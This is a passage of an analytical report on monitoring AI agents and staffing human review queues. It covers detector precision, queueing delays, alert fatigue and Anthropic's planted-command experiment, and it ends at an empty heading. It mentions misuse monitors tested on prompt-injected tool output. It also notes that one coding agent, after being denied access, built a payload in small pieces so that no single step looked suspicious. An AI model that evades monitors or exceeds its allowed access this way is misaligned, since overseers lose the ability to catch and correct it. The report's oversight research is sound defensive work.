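These figures also show how many false successes each extra block of reviews finds. Out of 1,000 runs with about 70 false successes, the first 50 reviews find 36, the next 50 find 14 and the next 100 find 12. Precision averages 31% across all 200 reviews (a 20% flag rate) but is only 12% for the last 100. The 12% figure is more useful to a manager deciding whether to pay for those last 100 reviews.

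The comparison between the classifier and the judge is uneven because their test sets had different failure rates. Precision equals recall times the base rate, divided by the flag rate, so the table implies that about 7% of runs were failures in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Advani tested the judge on a smaller set, with roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones. When 45% of runs are failures, the top 10% of runs can contain at most 22% of the failures. The judge caught 13% of failures when it could have caught at most 22%, while the classifier could have caught 100%.

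The judge's precision is inflated for the same reason. If its error rates stayed the same at a 7% base rate, reviewing the top 10% would give a recall of about 16% and a precision of about 11%, compared with the classifier's 50% precision. The classifier would still find more than four times as many false successes, so Advani's main conclusion holds. The classifier also has a higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, at 0.83 compared with the judge's 0.64.

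A real queue would be harder than this test. The classifier only had to separate false successes from true ones, so the test left out 1,114 runs where the agent failed and admitted it, or ended ambiguously. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of the tasks it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged 0.67.

### Monitors with no usable threshold

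Some detectors can't meet a small review budget at any threshold. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested language-model monitors that rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how suspicious an agent's run is. If a monitor gives the top score to a quarter of harmless runs, even the strictest threshold flags a quarter of them. An operator could review a random sample of the tied runs, but the scores wouldn't help the operator choose among them.

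In one part of the benchmark, the agent reads tool output containing planted instructions and either obeys them, which makes the run harmful, or refuses, which makes it harmless. Pramod and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, but two monitors couldn't get their rates below 63% and 86%. These monitors seem to react to the planted instructions themselves, which also appear in the harmless runs. When Pramod and colleagues had one of the two rate only the agent's own actions, it caught 99.7% of the harmful runs within the 10% limit.

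Monitors that rate the agent's actions wrongly flagged a different set of harmless runs, in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and the agent refuses as soon as it would have to do something harmful. With most of the underlying models, the monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these runs. A large number of failed attacks could therefore overload a review queue even if the agent handled every one correctly.

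Misuse is common in benchmarks but rare in practice, so Pramod and colleagues reject F1 and instead report the catch rate within a false-alarm limit. They note that this limit is nearly the same as a limit on all escalations when misuse is rare. For example, B's 2% false-alarm rate means escalating 2.1% of cases at a base rate of 0.1%, but 8.8% at 10%. Their 10% limit is still high for a small team. In the example, it would allow 990 false alarms a day, over three times as many cases as the reviewers can examine.

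### About 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of runs

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents sends people far fewer cases than any of these tests suggest. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported in March that the monitor had raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months, or about seven a day. If the "tens of millions" of monitored runs were 20 million, OpenAI escalated one run in 20,000. Detector B's 2% false-alarm rate would have produced about 400,000 false alarms on the same traffic.

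The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. Reading whole sessions creates fewer chances for a false alarm than scoring every step, and it can reveal patterns that no single step shows. In one case, an agent that had been denied access built a payload in small pieces so that none looked obviously wrong.

The figures don't give the monitor's precision, because IT Brief UK doesn't report how many alerts were real misbehaviour and how many were employees' tests, or how many low-severity alerts there were. The units don't quite match either, since alerts are counted in conversations and traffic in runs. No real conversation was rated at the highest severity level, but that is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised one that deserved it.

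The largest gap in the published figures is the number of failures the monitor missed, which could be zero or more than half of them. If one run in 10,000 was a failure, there were 2,000 failures in 20 million runs, and the monitor missed at least half of them even if all 1,000 alerts were genuine. If one run in a million was a failure, there were only 20, so the monitor could have caught every one, and nearly all the alerts were tests or false alarms.

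OpenAI offers one piece of evidence about misses: the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. If there were only ten such reports, flagging all of them would be compatible with a catch rate as low as 74%. Employees also report only what they notice, and a failure that is hard for a person to notice may be hard for the monitor too. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

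Checking a random sample of unflagged runs would measure the misses directly, but when failures are rare, the sample has to be large. If reviewers checked 30,000 runs and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in 10,000 was a miss. At five minutes per run, that would take 2,500 hours. Even then, 20 million unflagged runs could contain up to about 2,000 missed failures.

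OpenAI has since changed the system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several layers of monitoring, from probes on the model's activations to an investigative agent, as well as audits of internal traffic. If each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, the rates multiply. Two independent layers with B's rates would flag 0.04% of sound cases, a fiftieth of what one layer flags, but would catch only 49% of failures. Reviewers would have a much shorter queue with much higher precision, but they could not tell from the queue that the share of missed failures had risen from 30% to 51%.

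## Reviewer capacity and waiting time

The number of cases sent to reviewers also affects how long each case waits, and the size of the effect depends on how busy the reviewers are. An extra case delays almost no others when reviewers have time to spare, but it holds up every case behind it when they are already busy nearly all day.

### How waiting time grows as the queue fills

Queueing theory describes a queue by two rates. The *arrival rate* is the number of cases that join the queue per day, and the *service rate* is the number that reviewers could finish per day if they never ran out of work. *Utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, or the share of time that reviewers are busy. The *stability condition* is that utilisation must be below 1, or the backlog keeps growing.

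In the simplest model of a stable queue:

mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The time in the system includes both the wait and the review itself. In the example, the whole team counts as one server that handles 300 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 1.6 minutes. Detector B escalates 268 cases a day at a false-alarm rate of 2%, so the mean time in the system is 1/(300 − 268), or 1/32, of a working day, which is 15 minutes.

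| Cases a day | Utilisation | Mean time per case | Added to the day's total by one more case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 228 | 76% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 268 | 89% | 15 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 290 | 97% | 48 minutes | 27 hours |
| 299 | 99.7% | 8 hours (a full day) | no limit |

The last column shows how much one more case per day adds to the total time that the day's cases spend in the system. At 150 cases a day, the extra case adds 6 minutes, about half of which is its own time. At 290, it adds 27 working hours, nearly all of it delay for other cases.

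A team that can review 300 cases a day therefore can't review cases promptly if an average of 300 a day arrive at random times. Reviewers lose time whenever the queue is empty, and they can't make it up later. To keep waits short, the operator has to leave some capacity unused. In the example, this has little effect on detection. Escalating 268 cases a day instead of 300 reduces the number of failures caught by about 2 a day for detector A and by less than 0.5 a day for detector B.

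The margin can disappear quickly if the AI gets worse. With B's threshold unchanged, a rise in the base rate from 1% to 1.4% increases the load to about 295 cases a day and the mean time to more than an hour and a half. At 1.5%, there are 302 cases a day and the queue is no longer stable. With a threshold set to catch 95% of failures, A would produce 2,075 cases a day, and the backlog after a five-day week would be about 30 days' work.

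### What the formula assumes and what bursts do

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and that every case stays in the queue until someone reviews it. The example also assumes that cases arrive only during working hours and that unfinished ones carry over to the next day.

Treating the team as one fast reviewer makes little difference here. With three reviewers who each take 4.8 minutes a case, the mean time at 268 cases a day would be 17 minutes instead of 15. A more serious limitation is that the formula gives a long-run average. At 299 cases a day, the mean time would take years to settle at a full day, so a team could run at that level for weeks without seeing how long the delays will get.

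*Queue & AI* gives a more general approximation:

mean wait ≈ utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (*a* + *s*) / 2 × mean review time

Here *a* measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and *s* measures how irregular the review times are. Each is a variance divided by the square of the mean, and both equal 1 in the simplest model. This version excludes the time spent on the review itself.

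Irregular review times can matter as much as long ones. Suppose 49 reviews in 50 take one minute and the other takes 31. The average is still 1.6 minutes, but at 268 cases a day the mean time in the system rises from 15 minutes to 54, because many cases wait behind a long review.

*Queue & AI* applies this to AI assistance. In its main example, a task takes people 1 hour without AI and 0.85 hours on average with it, but the first check misses some AI errors, which come back as long repairs. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait under the formula is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because at that load the time saved on each task outweighs the effect of more variable task times.

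Missed failures can return to a review team in the same way. Suppose 3 of the 30 failures that B misses each day come back, and each takes as long to repair as ten reviews. The team's daily workload then rises from the equivalent of 268 reviews to 298, and the average wait is several hours.

Waits are longer when cases arrive in bursts, even if the number of cases stays the same. Raising *a* from 1 to 4 increases the mean time from 15 to 35 minutes at 268 cases a day, and from 48 minutes to about two hours at 290. Coding agents are likely to produce bursts because false alarms tend to cluster in the same task.

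A busy day also creates a backlog. If 350 cases arrive in one day, about 50 are still waiting at closing time. On an ordinary day, 268 cases arrive and the team has time for only 32 more, so clearing the backlog takes about a day and a half.

In real queues, arrivals can be random within a day while the average rate varies a lot between days. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, found this pattern at a hospital where radiologists read scans from a shared queue. Within each day, the gaps between scans fitted the random-arrival assumption almost perfectly. But the average gap in working hours, 2.17 minutes overall, ranged from about 1.6 minutes on busy days to 2.7 on quiet ones. At 1.6 minutes, scans would have arrived faster than three radiologists could read them.

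### What a delay costs

Review delays affect different cases depending on whether the AI has to wait for the review. If the system holds each escalated action until someone approves it, it mostly delays sound actions, which would have been safe without review. When detector B escalates 268 cases a day, 198 sound actions wait 15 minutes each, which adds up to about 50 hours of delayed work a day.

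At the same false-alarm rate, Detector A also stops 198 sound actions, but it delays them by only 22 hours in total because it escalates 40 fewer failures and so has a shorter queue. The same number of false alarms can therefore cause more delay with the detector that catches more failures.

If the action has already happened, waiting for review doesn't harm sound cases, but it leaves failures unnoticed for longer. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works this way, reading each session after it ends. In the example, B's 70 escalated failures would go unnoticed for a combined 17.5 hours a day. The harm from this delay depends on the failure. A leaked password becomes more dangerous the longer it goes unchanged, but reviewing sooner won't bring back a deleted file that has no backup.

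Metrics computed only from scores and labels don't measure reviewer capacity or waiting time, because scores and labels don't include when cases arrive or how long reviews take. If all 268 cases arrived at nine in the morning instead of throughout the day, the mean waiting time would rise from 15 minutes to 3.6 hours, but AUROC, FPR95, AURC and precision would stay the same.

Adding a fixed cost per review doesn't solve this. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compares ways of deferring cases to people on 15 datasets, including fraud and medical records. It counts the costs of missed cases, false alarms and reviews, and calculates the review cost above which deferral is no longer worthwhile. But it assigns every review the same cost, whether the reviewer is idle or has 200 cases waiting.

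### Escalation rules that respond to the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, make the penalty for a review depend on the backlog. In each round a question arrives, and the system either gives a language model's answer or sends the question to a queue for experts. The objective is to minimise the sum of the penalties for wrong answers given, for expert reviews, and for every question waiting in each round.

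The best policy compares the expected loss from a wrong answer with the cost of a review plus the extra waiting it causes. As the queue grows, the system accepts answers it would otherwise have deferred, and when the queue is full it accepts everything.

In an experiment on synthetic data, when the expert handled cases immediately, the system deferred any answer that was less than 87.5% likely to be right, which is exactly the cutoff Chow's rule gives for those costs. When the expert finished a case in only one round out of five, the average cutoff fell to 27%, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 99% to 77%.

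The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first, and the system can estimate it only from the experts' answers. It therefore starts with pessimistic estimates, so that it keeps deferring until it has enough evidence. A version that used its early averages directly sometimes did far worse. If the model happened to be right a few times at one confidence level, this version stopped deferring there and got no more expert answers to correct its estimate.

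Saketos and colleagues also tested the policy on medical exam questions with a small Qwen model. They measured *regret*, the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the model's accuracy from the start. With slow experts, the best queue-aware version had a regret of 36 over 50,000 questions, while the same learning rule without queue information had a regret of 8,605. When experts answered immediately, both had a regret of 42, so the difference came entirely from the queue.

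The ratio of more than 200 overstates the difference between the policies, because the better policy's regret was close to zero. Ignoring the queue raised regret by 0.17 per question, about two-thirds of the cost of one review. The questions and model answers were real, but the arrivals and review times were simulated, and the experts never made mistakes.

This test set the penalty for a wrong answer at only four times the penalty for a review. With a much higher penalty for wrong answers, the policy would keep deferring for longer as the queue filled, but it would still let every answer through without review once the queue was full. The model doesn't include the option of pausing the AI until reviewers catch up, which may be the safest response when failures are serious.

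*Queue & AI* asks how long a reviewer should spend on each AI draft when other work is waiting. The objective is to minimise the cost of review time, which rises as the queue fills, plus the expected cost of errors that escape. The best policy is to check a draft only if:

probability of an error > cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

Above that cutoff, riskier drafts get more time. In a calculated example, the AI starts producing risky drafts more often. Reviewers then have more to check, so the queue gets longer and their time becomes scarcer, which raises the cutoff from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 20% chance of an error would get checked before the change but pass unread after it. One with a 50% chance would still get checked, but for only about a quarter as long.

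These results come from theory and calculations with invented parameters, not workplace data. They also assume that reviewers weigh the trade-offs perfectly, so neither tiredness nor carelessness causes the drop in checking. An operator who sees shorter reviews on busy days can't conclude from that alone that the reviewers are at fault.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, limit workload directly. They aim to maximise accuracy while each person or model handles a fixed share of the tasks in the long run. Their policy predicts each one's accuracy on a task, lowers the score of any that has recently had more than its share, and assigns the task to the one with the highest score.

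With one AI and one reviewer, the ideal policy sends the reviewer the cases where the reviewer's advantage over the AI is largest, which aren't necessarily the most suspicious ones. If the reviewer would probably get a hard case wrong too, their time is better spent on a case where they can help. A suspicion score can't distinguish between these cases because it estimates only whether the AI has failed.

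In Wu and colleagues' tests, the policy made fewer errors than random assignment at every split of the work. The data included real medical images, bank records and exam questions, but the order in which tasks arrived was simulated. Most tests divided work between two models, and one paired a human annotator with an image classifier.

The method's "virtual queue" is a running count of who has had too much work, and the method does not penalize waiting. Assigning tasks in groups of 100 reduced errors slightly compared with assigning them one at a time, because the policy could compare tasks before choosing, but this result does not account for the time tasks spend waiting to be assigned. An operator who ranks a whole day's cases and reviews the top 300 has a similar advantage, but the first cases of the day then wait for hours.

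### Judging a detector by the waiting time it saves

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have developed a measure of triage software that includes waiting. The software flags scans that may show an urgent condition and moves them to the front of the radiologist's list. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) measures how much sooner, on average, a radiologist starts reading a scan from a patient who has the condition with the software than without it.

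The calculation combines the software's catch rate with the waits in two parts of the queue:

mean wait of diseased patients = catch rate × wait of flagged scans + (1 − catch rate) × wait of unflagged scans

The time saved is the mean wait without the software minus the mean wait with it. False alarms reduce the saving because they take up places at the front of the list. Each point in the ROC diagram therefore has its own time saving for a given workload. The saving is zero if the software flags nothing or everything, because the order doesn't change.

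In the main example, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time, and 10% of patients have the condition. The software catches 95% of those cases and has a false-alarm rate of 11%, the averages for 82 devices cleared by the FDA. It saves patients with the condition about 36 minutes each. This result comes from theory and simulation, and assumes that the radiologist interrupts other work as soon as a flagged scan arrives.

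Standard formulas for priority queues show where the 36 minutes come from. Without the software, every scan waits 40 minutes on average. With it, flagged scans wait about 2 minutes and unflagged ones about 49. Most diseased patients therefore wait about 38 minutes less, but the 5% that the software misses wait about 9 minutes longer.

The FDA researchers also estimate how saving time affects patients' health. For one type of stroke, they cite evidence that treating patients 15 minutes sooner reduces disability in 3.9% of them. If the benefit grows linearly with the time saved, saving 36 minutes would help about 9%. Few operators of coding agents could make a similar estimate of the harm their delays cause.

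Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on 11,252 real chest scans from before and after a hospital installed software to flag blood clots in the lungs. They measured the time from the scan to the first report for patients who had a clot.

| | Before | After | Measured saving | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min | 2.1 min |

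The same software saved 22 minutes per patient in busy hours and almost none in quiet hours. With three radiologists, the hospital's arrival and reading times imply a utilisation of about 95% in working hours and 64% otherwise. The model predicts that a fourth radiologist would have cut the working-hours saving to nearly zero. Comparing AUROCs would not show these differences, because the detector is the same in every case.

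The evidence for the model is good but not conclusive. The working-hours saving could plausibly be from 6 to 39 minutes, and the other saving from −11 to 17 minutes, so chance could explain some of the difference. The study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The researchers also had to assume how many radiologists were available. The department usually had three or four, and the predictions in the table use three.

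Time saved is a suitable metric when someone eventually reads every case, and it can rank detectors differently from a count of failures caught. Suppose a larger team reviews all 10,000 of the example's daily cases at 80% utilisation and uses a detector only to decide the order. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, A cuts the average wait of a failure by 28% and B by 69%. But this team can flag more cases. At the best threshold for each detector, A cuts the wait by 89% and B by 76%, so A is better for ordering a queue that the team will finish. With 300 reviews a day, nobody reviews the cases that the detector doesn't escalate, and B is still better.

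## Reviewer accuracy and alert fatigue

The standard metrics count every escalated failure as stopped, but review stops a failure only if the reviewer recognises it. In a large test published in August 2026, people approved a planted dangerous command about six times out of seven. The choice of detector and threshold can also affect reviewers' accuracy, because it determines how many cases they see and how many of those are failures.

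### Adding human errors to the risk-coverage curve

Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, extend the risk-coverage curve to include the person who takes over when the AI is unsure. Their *joint risk-coverage curve* plots the following sum against coverage, with both parts as shares of all cases:

joint risk = AI errors on the cases it decides + human errors on the cases it refers

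The combined error rate of the AI and the doctors equals the AI's error rate at 100% coverage and the doctors' error rate at 0%. A confidence score that ranks cases at random gives a straight line between those two points. A useful score gives a curve that dips below both error rates. An ordinary risk-coverage curve has no such dip because it leaves out what happens to referred cases, so referring everything always looks best.

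Sixty-six doctors assessed ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries, giving about 14 opinions per examination. Tissue analysis established the correct diagnoses. Both the doctors and the AI made more errors on cases where the AI was unsure, but the doctors did better than the AI on those cases and worse on cases where it was confident. Referring more cases to the doctors therefore improved performance up to a point and then worsened it. At the best coverage, every joint system beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone. On images from unfamiliar scanners, the gain in F1 was about 4%, and the doctors' workload fell by 75%.

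The ranking of methods also changed. Temperature scaling, a simple adjustment to the AI's probabilities, came fourth of seven on AURC and fifth on AUROC, but it gave the best joint system on familiar kinds of images. The method with the highest AUROC had the lowest joint score over coverages from 50% to 100%. However, that score ranged only from 0.388 to 0.394, and the test set had just 278 patients. Konuk and colleagues also compared each method at its best coverage, which a hospital couldn't know in advance.

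Their result doesn't transfer directly to a queue where reviewers can only approve or stop an action, because those reviewers can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, as a doctor who takes over a case can. If they approve a failure, the outcome is no worse than it would have been without review. They may wrongly stop sound actions, but extra escalations let more failures through only if they make reviewers worse at recognising failures among the other cases. The ultrasound study couldn't detect that effect, because each doctor's recorded opinion stayed the same however many cases the AI referred.

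### How far the reviewer catch rate can fall

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, detector B escalates 268 cases a day, including 70 failures. If reviewers recognise 90% of those, they stop 63. Lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 10% raises the workload to 1,070 cases, including 80 failures. To stop 63 of the 80, reviewers must still recognise 79%, and below that the extra 802 reviews do more harm than good. In general:

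break-even catch rate = old reviewer catch rate × failures escalated before / failures escalated after

Detector A has a much wider margin. The same change in its false-alarm rate raises the number of escalated failures from 30 to 80, so the reviewer catch rate could fall from 90% to 34% before the change became harmful.

Whether B's reviewers could stay above 79% depends partly on staffing. At five minutes each, 1,070 reviews take 89 hours a day. If the existing team had to fit them into its 25 hours, each case would get 1.4 minutes. Hiring more people would fix the time shortage, but failures would still make up only 7.5% of the cases reviewed, instead of 26%. Research on human reviewers suggests that both a heavier load and rarer failures can affect accuracy, though the evidence on load is mixed.

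### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The most direct evidence on coding agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In its manual setting, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text was different.

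The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that screens each command blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The published figures also allow a full comparison:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers recognised 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they were less helpful where the check had failed. Multiplying a detector's catch rate by an average reviewer catch rate assumes that the two are independent, and here that would have overstated the benefit of adding the testers.

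Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have stopped about 179 commands and still approved about 870.

The 13.6% figure probably doesn't apply to all reviewers. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and a command that would be alarming on a work computer may seem harmless in a disposable environment. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. The testers were also doing a coding task, whereas a dedicated reviewer's only job is to judge the cases.

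Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the result to explain why it was making the check the default. It doesn't say how often the check or the testers blocked safe commands in this study, which limits the comparison because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gap of 75 percentage points is still too large to be due to sampling error.

The effect of session length is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts when it appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A long run of harmless prompts also gives people good reason to expect another harmless one, even if they aren't tired.

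Anthropic's data from ordinary use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 1% were failures. People can also reject a plan simply because they want something else.

Many users also avoid the prompts altogether, so reviewers catch no failures in the commands that run without one. Sixty-two percent have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

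Anthropic also re-graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46% to 96%.

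An override isn't necessarily a mistake, although people often cite such figures as proof of alert fatigue. The experts in those studies judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary-care clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts about drug interactions. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most, and considered 68% appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

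*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One combination of blood-thinning drugs produced half of the alerts. A high override rate can therefore mean that alerts have low precision, that the people reading them have stopped paying attention, or both.

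Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared two possible kinds of alert fatigue: *cognitive overload*, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters, and *desensitisation*, in which people respond less and less to an alert they have seen many times. Their data covered 112 primary-care clinicians and about 1.6 million alerts over three and a half years.

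Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference. Responses to six newly introduced reminders showed no general decline over time, although six is a small number.

These results fit overload better than desensitisation, and suggest that an operator should first look for duplicate alerts. But Ancker and colleagues didn't check which overrides were mistakes. If the extra reminders were less useful, accepting fewer of them was the right response and not a sign of fatigue.

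### False alerts in security work

Measuring the reviewer catch rate requires cases with known answers. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) used such cases to study the work of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. It cites earlier research reporting that up to 99% of the alerts in these centres can be false.

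The experiment recruited participants from a university's computing courses, mailing lists and security office, and analysed the results of 51 of them. Each judged 50 alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. For one group, 25 of the alerts were real attacks. For the other, only 7 were. Nobody knew which group they were in. (The paper calls the share of alerts that are false the "false alarm rate", so its 50% and 86% are one minus precision.)

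| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of real attacks recognised | 83% | 86% |
| Mean share of real attacks recognised | 78% | 69% |
| Median precision of the participants' decisions | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for all alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The clearest difference was that the group with more false alerts took about 40% longer. The difference in the share of attacks recognised could easily be due to chance. With only seven real attacks per person in one group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large decline in that share.

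Most of the fall in precision follows from the change in base rate, although the paper interprets it as worse performance. If the group with 25 real attacks had made errors at the same rates on the other group's alerts, its precision would have been between 30% and 40%. Both groups judged about three-quarters of their alerts correctly. The experiment also lasted under an hour, so it provides little evidence about performance over a full shift.

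### Missing failures because they are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

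Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting in a laboratory and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

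The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. They also point out that the opposite error, wrongly flagging a healthy patient, was somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance. A radiologist who expects more cancer would probably miss fewer cases and wrongly flag more healthy patients.

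For detector B, lowering the threshold cuts the share of failures in the queue from 26% to 7.5%. Interpolating between the laboratory figures gives reviewer catch rates of about 89% before the change and 82% after it. The lower rate is just above the break-even point, so reviewers would stop about 3 more failures a day but would have to do 802 more reviews. The laboratory task was a visual search, so this is only a rough estimate for people who read commands. It suggests that a detector's precision helps reviewers recognise failures as well as saving them time. Without a detector, only 1% of the cases they saw would be failures.

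Several obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect don't work well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts that failed to remove it, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Results on having two people search the same image are mixed.

Planting known targets is more promising. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of these real targets when the experiment also included 50 displays with immediate feedback. A T appeared in half of the extra displays in one version and in all of them in another. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets help because they make targets seem more common, not because of the feedback.

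The benefit was mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. An operator who plants examples of deleted directories in a queue may therefore make reviewers better at noticing deleted directories but no better at noticing leaked passwords. Planted cases also use up reviews that could have gone to real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

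### Does accuracy fall during a long session?

The idea that attention fades with time comes from the Second World War, when researchers found that radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Laboratory experiments have since reproduced this *vigilance decrement* many times. There is much less evidence from real work, and the largest study had a different result.

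*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts. It tracked how performance changed over up to 200 consecutive cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, which is more than two hours' work for most readers. The share of cancers detected did not measurably change. Readers became faster, from 74 seconds per case to 55, and recalled fewer women for further tests, from 4.66% to 3.24%. Since they found about as many cancers, most of the recalls they avoided were false alarms.

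Harder cases coming first is an unlikely explanation for the drop in recalls, because in half of the study two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on. A modest loss of accuracy is still possible. If the trend was steady, the uncertainty range includes a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer over 200 cases. In a similar Norwegian study of 610,104 women, cancer detections fell by 5% and false positives by 19% over the first 100 cases.

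Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers kept their ability to distinguish cancer from healthy tissue, but searched for less time and became less willing to recall anyone. If the readers had been recalling many women with only faint signs of cancer, they can recall fewer without missing many more cancers. A reviewer who already stops very few actions can't cut back as much without letting more harmful ones through.

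These results are evidence against a general rule that people perform worse after a fixed number of cases. However, the readers were experts who chose their own pace and breaks, and reading scans was their only task. A developer who has to approve commands during other work has none of those advantages.

### Telling the causes apart

*Automation bias* can lower the reviewer catch rate even when the reviewer is rested and failures are common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. A related tendency, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Reviewers of coding agents typically see the agent's proposed action first, often with a plausible explanation. The paper argues that current agents are badly designed for oversight,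 but it is a position paper and doesn't measure how many failures reviewers miss because of automation bias.

In a review queue, the bias could lead a reviewer who trusts the agent to approve a bad action, or one who trusts the detector to stop a good action because it has a high suspicion score.

Fatigue, the rarity of failures and automation bias call for different remedies. Shorter shifts may help tired reviewers, but they won't make failures more common. A higher escalation threshold reduces the load and usually raises the share of failures in the queue, but it doesn't stop reviewers from deferring to the agent. Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the agent's explanation might reduce this deference, but it would slow reviews.

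Planted failures can help show an operator why a team misses failures. If reviewers catch fewer of them late in a shift than early, with the same mix of cases throughout, the cause is probably fatigue. If they catch fewer in queues with lower precision, even at the start of a shift, the cause is more likely the rarity of real failures. Hiding the agent's explanation for a random half of the planted cases would test for automation bias. Anthropic's study didn't vary time, precision or explanations separately. It planted a single dangerous command in each long run of prompts, so fatigue, rarity and automation bias could all have contributed to the testers' misses.

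### Models that assume a tiring reviewer

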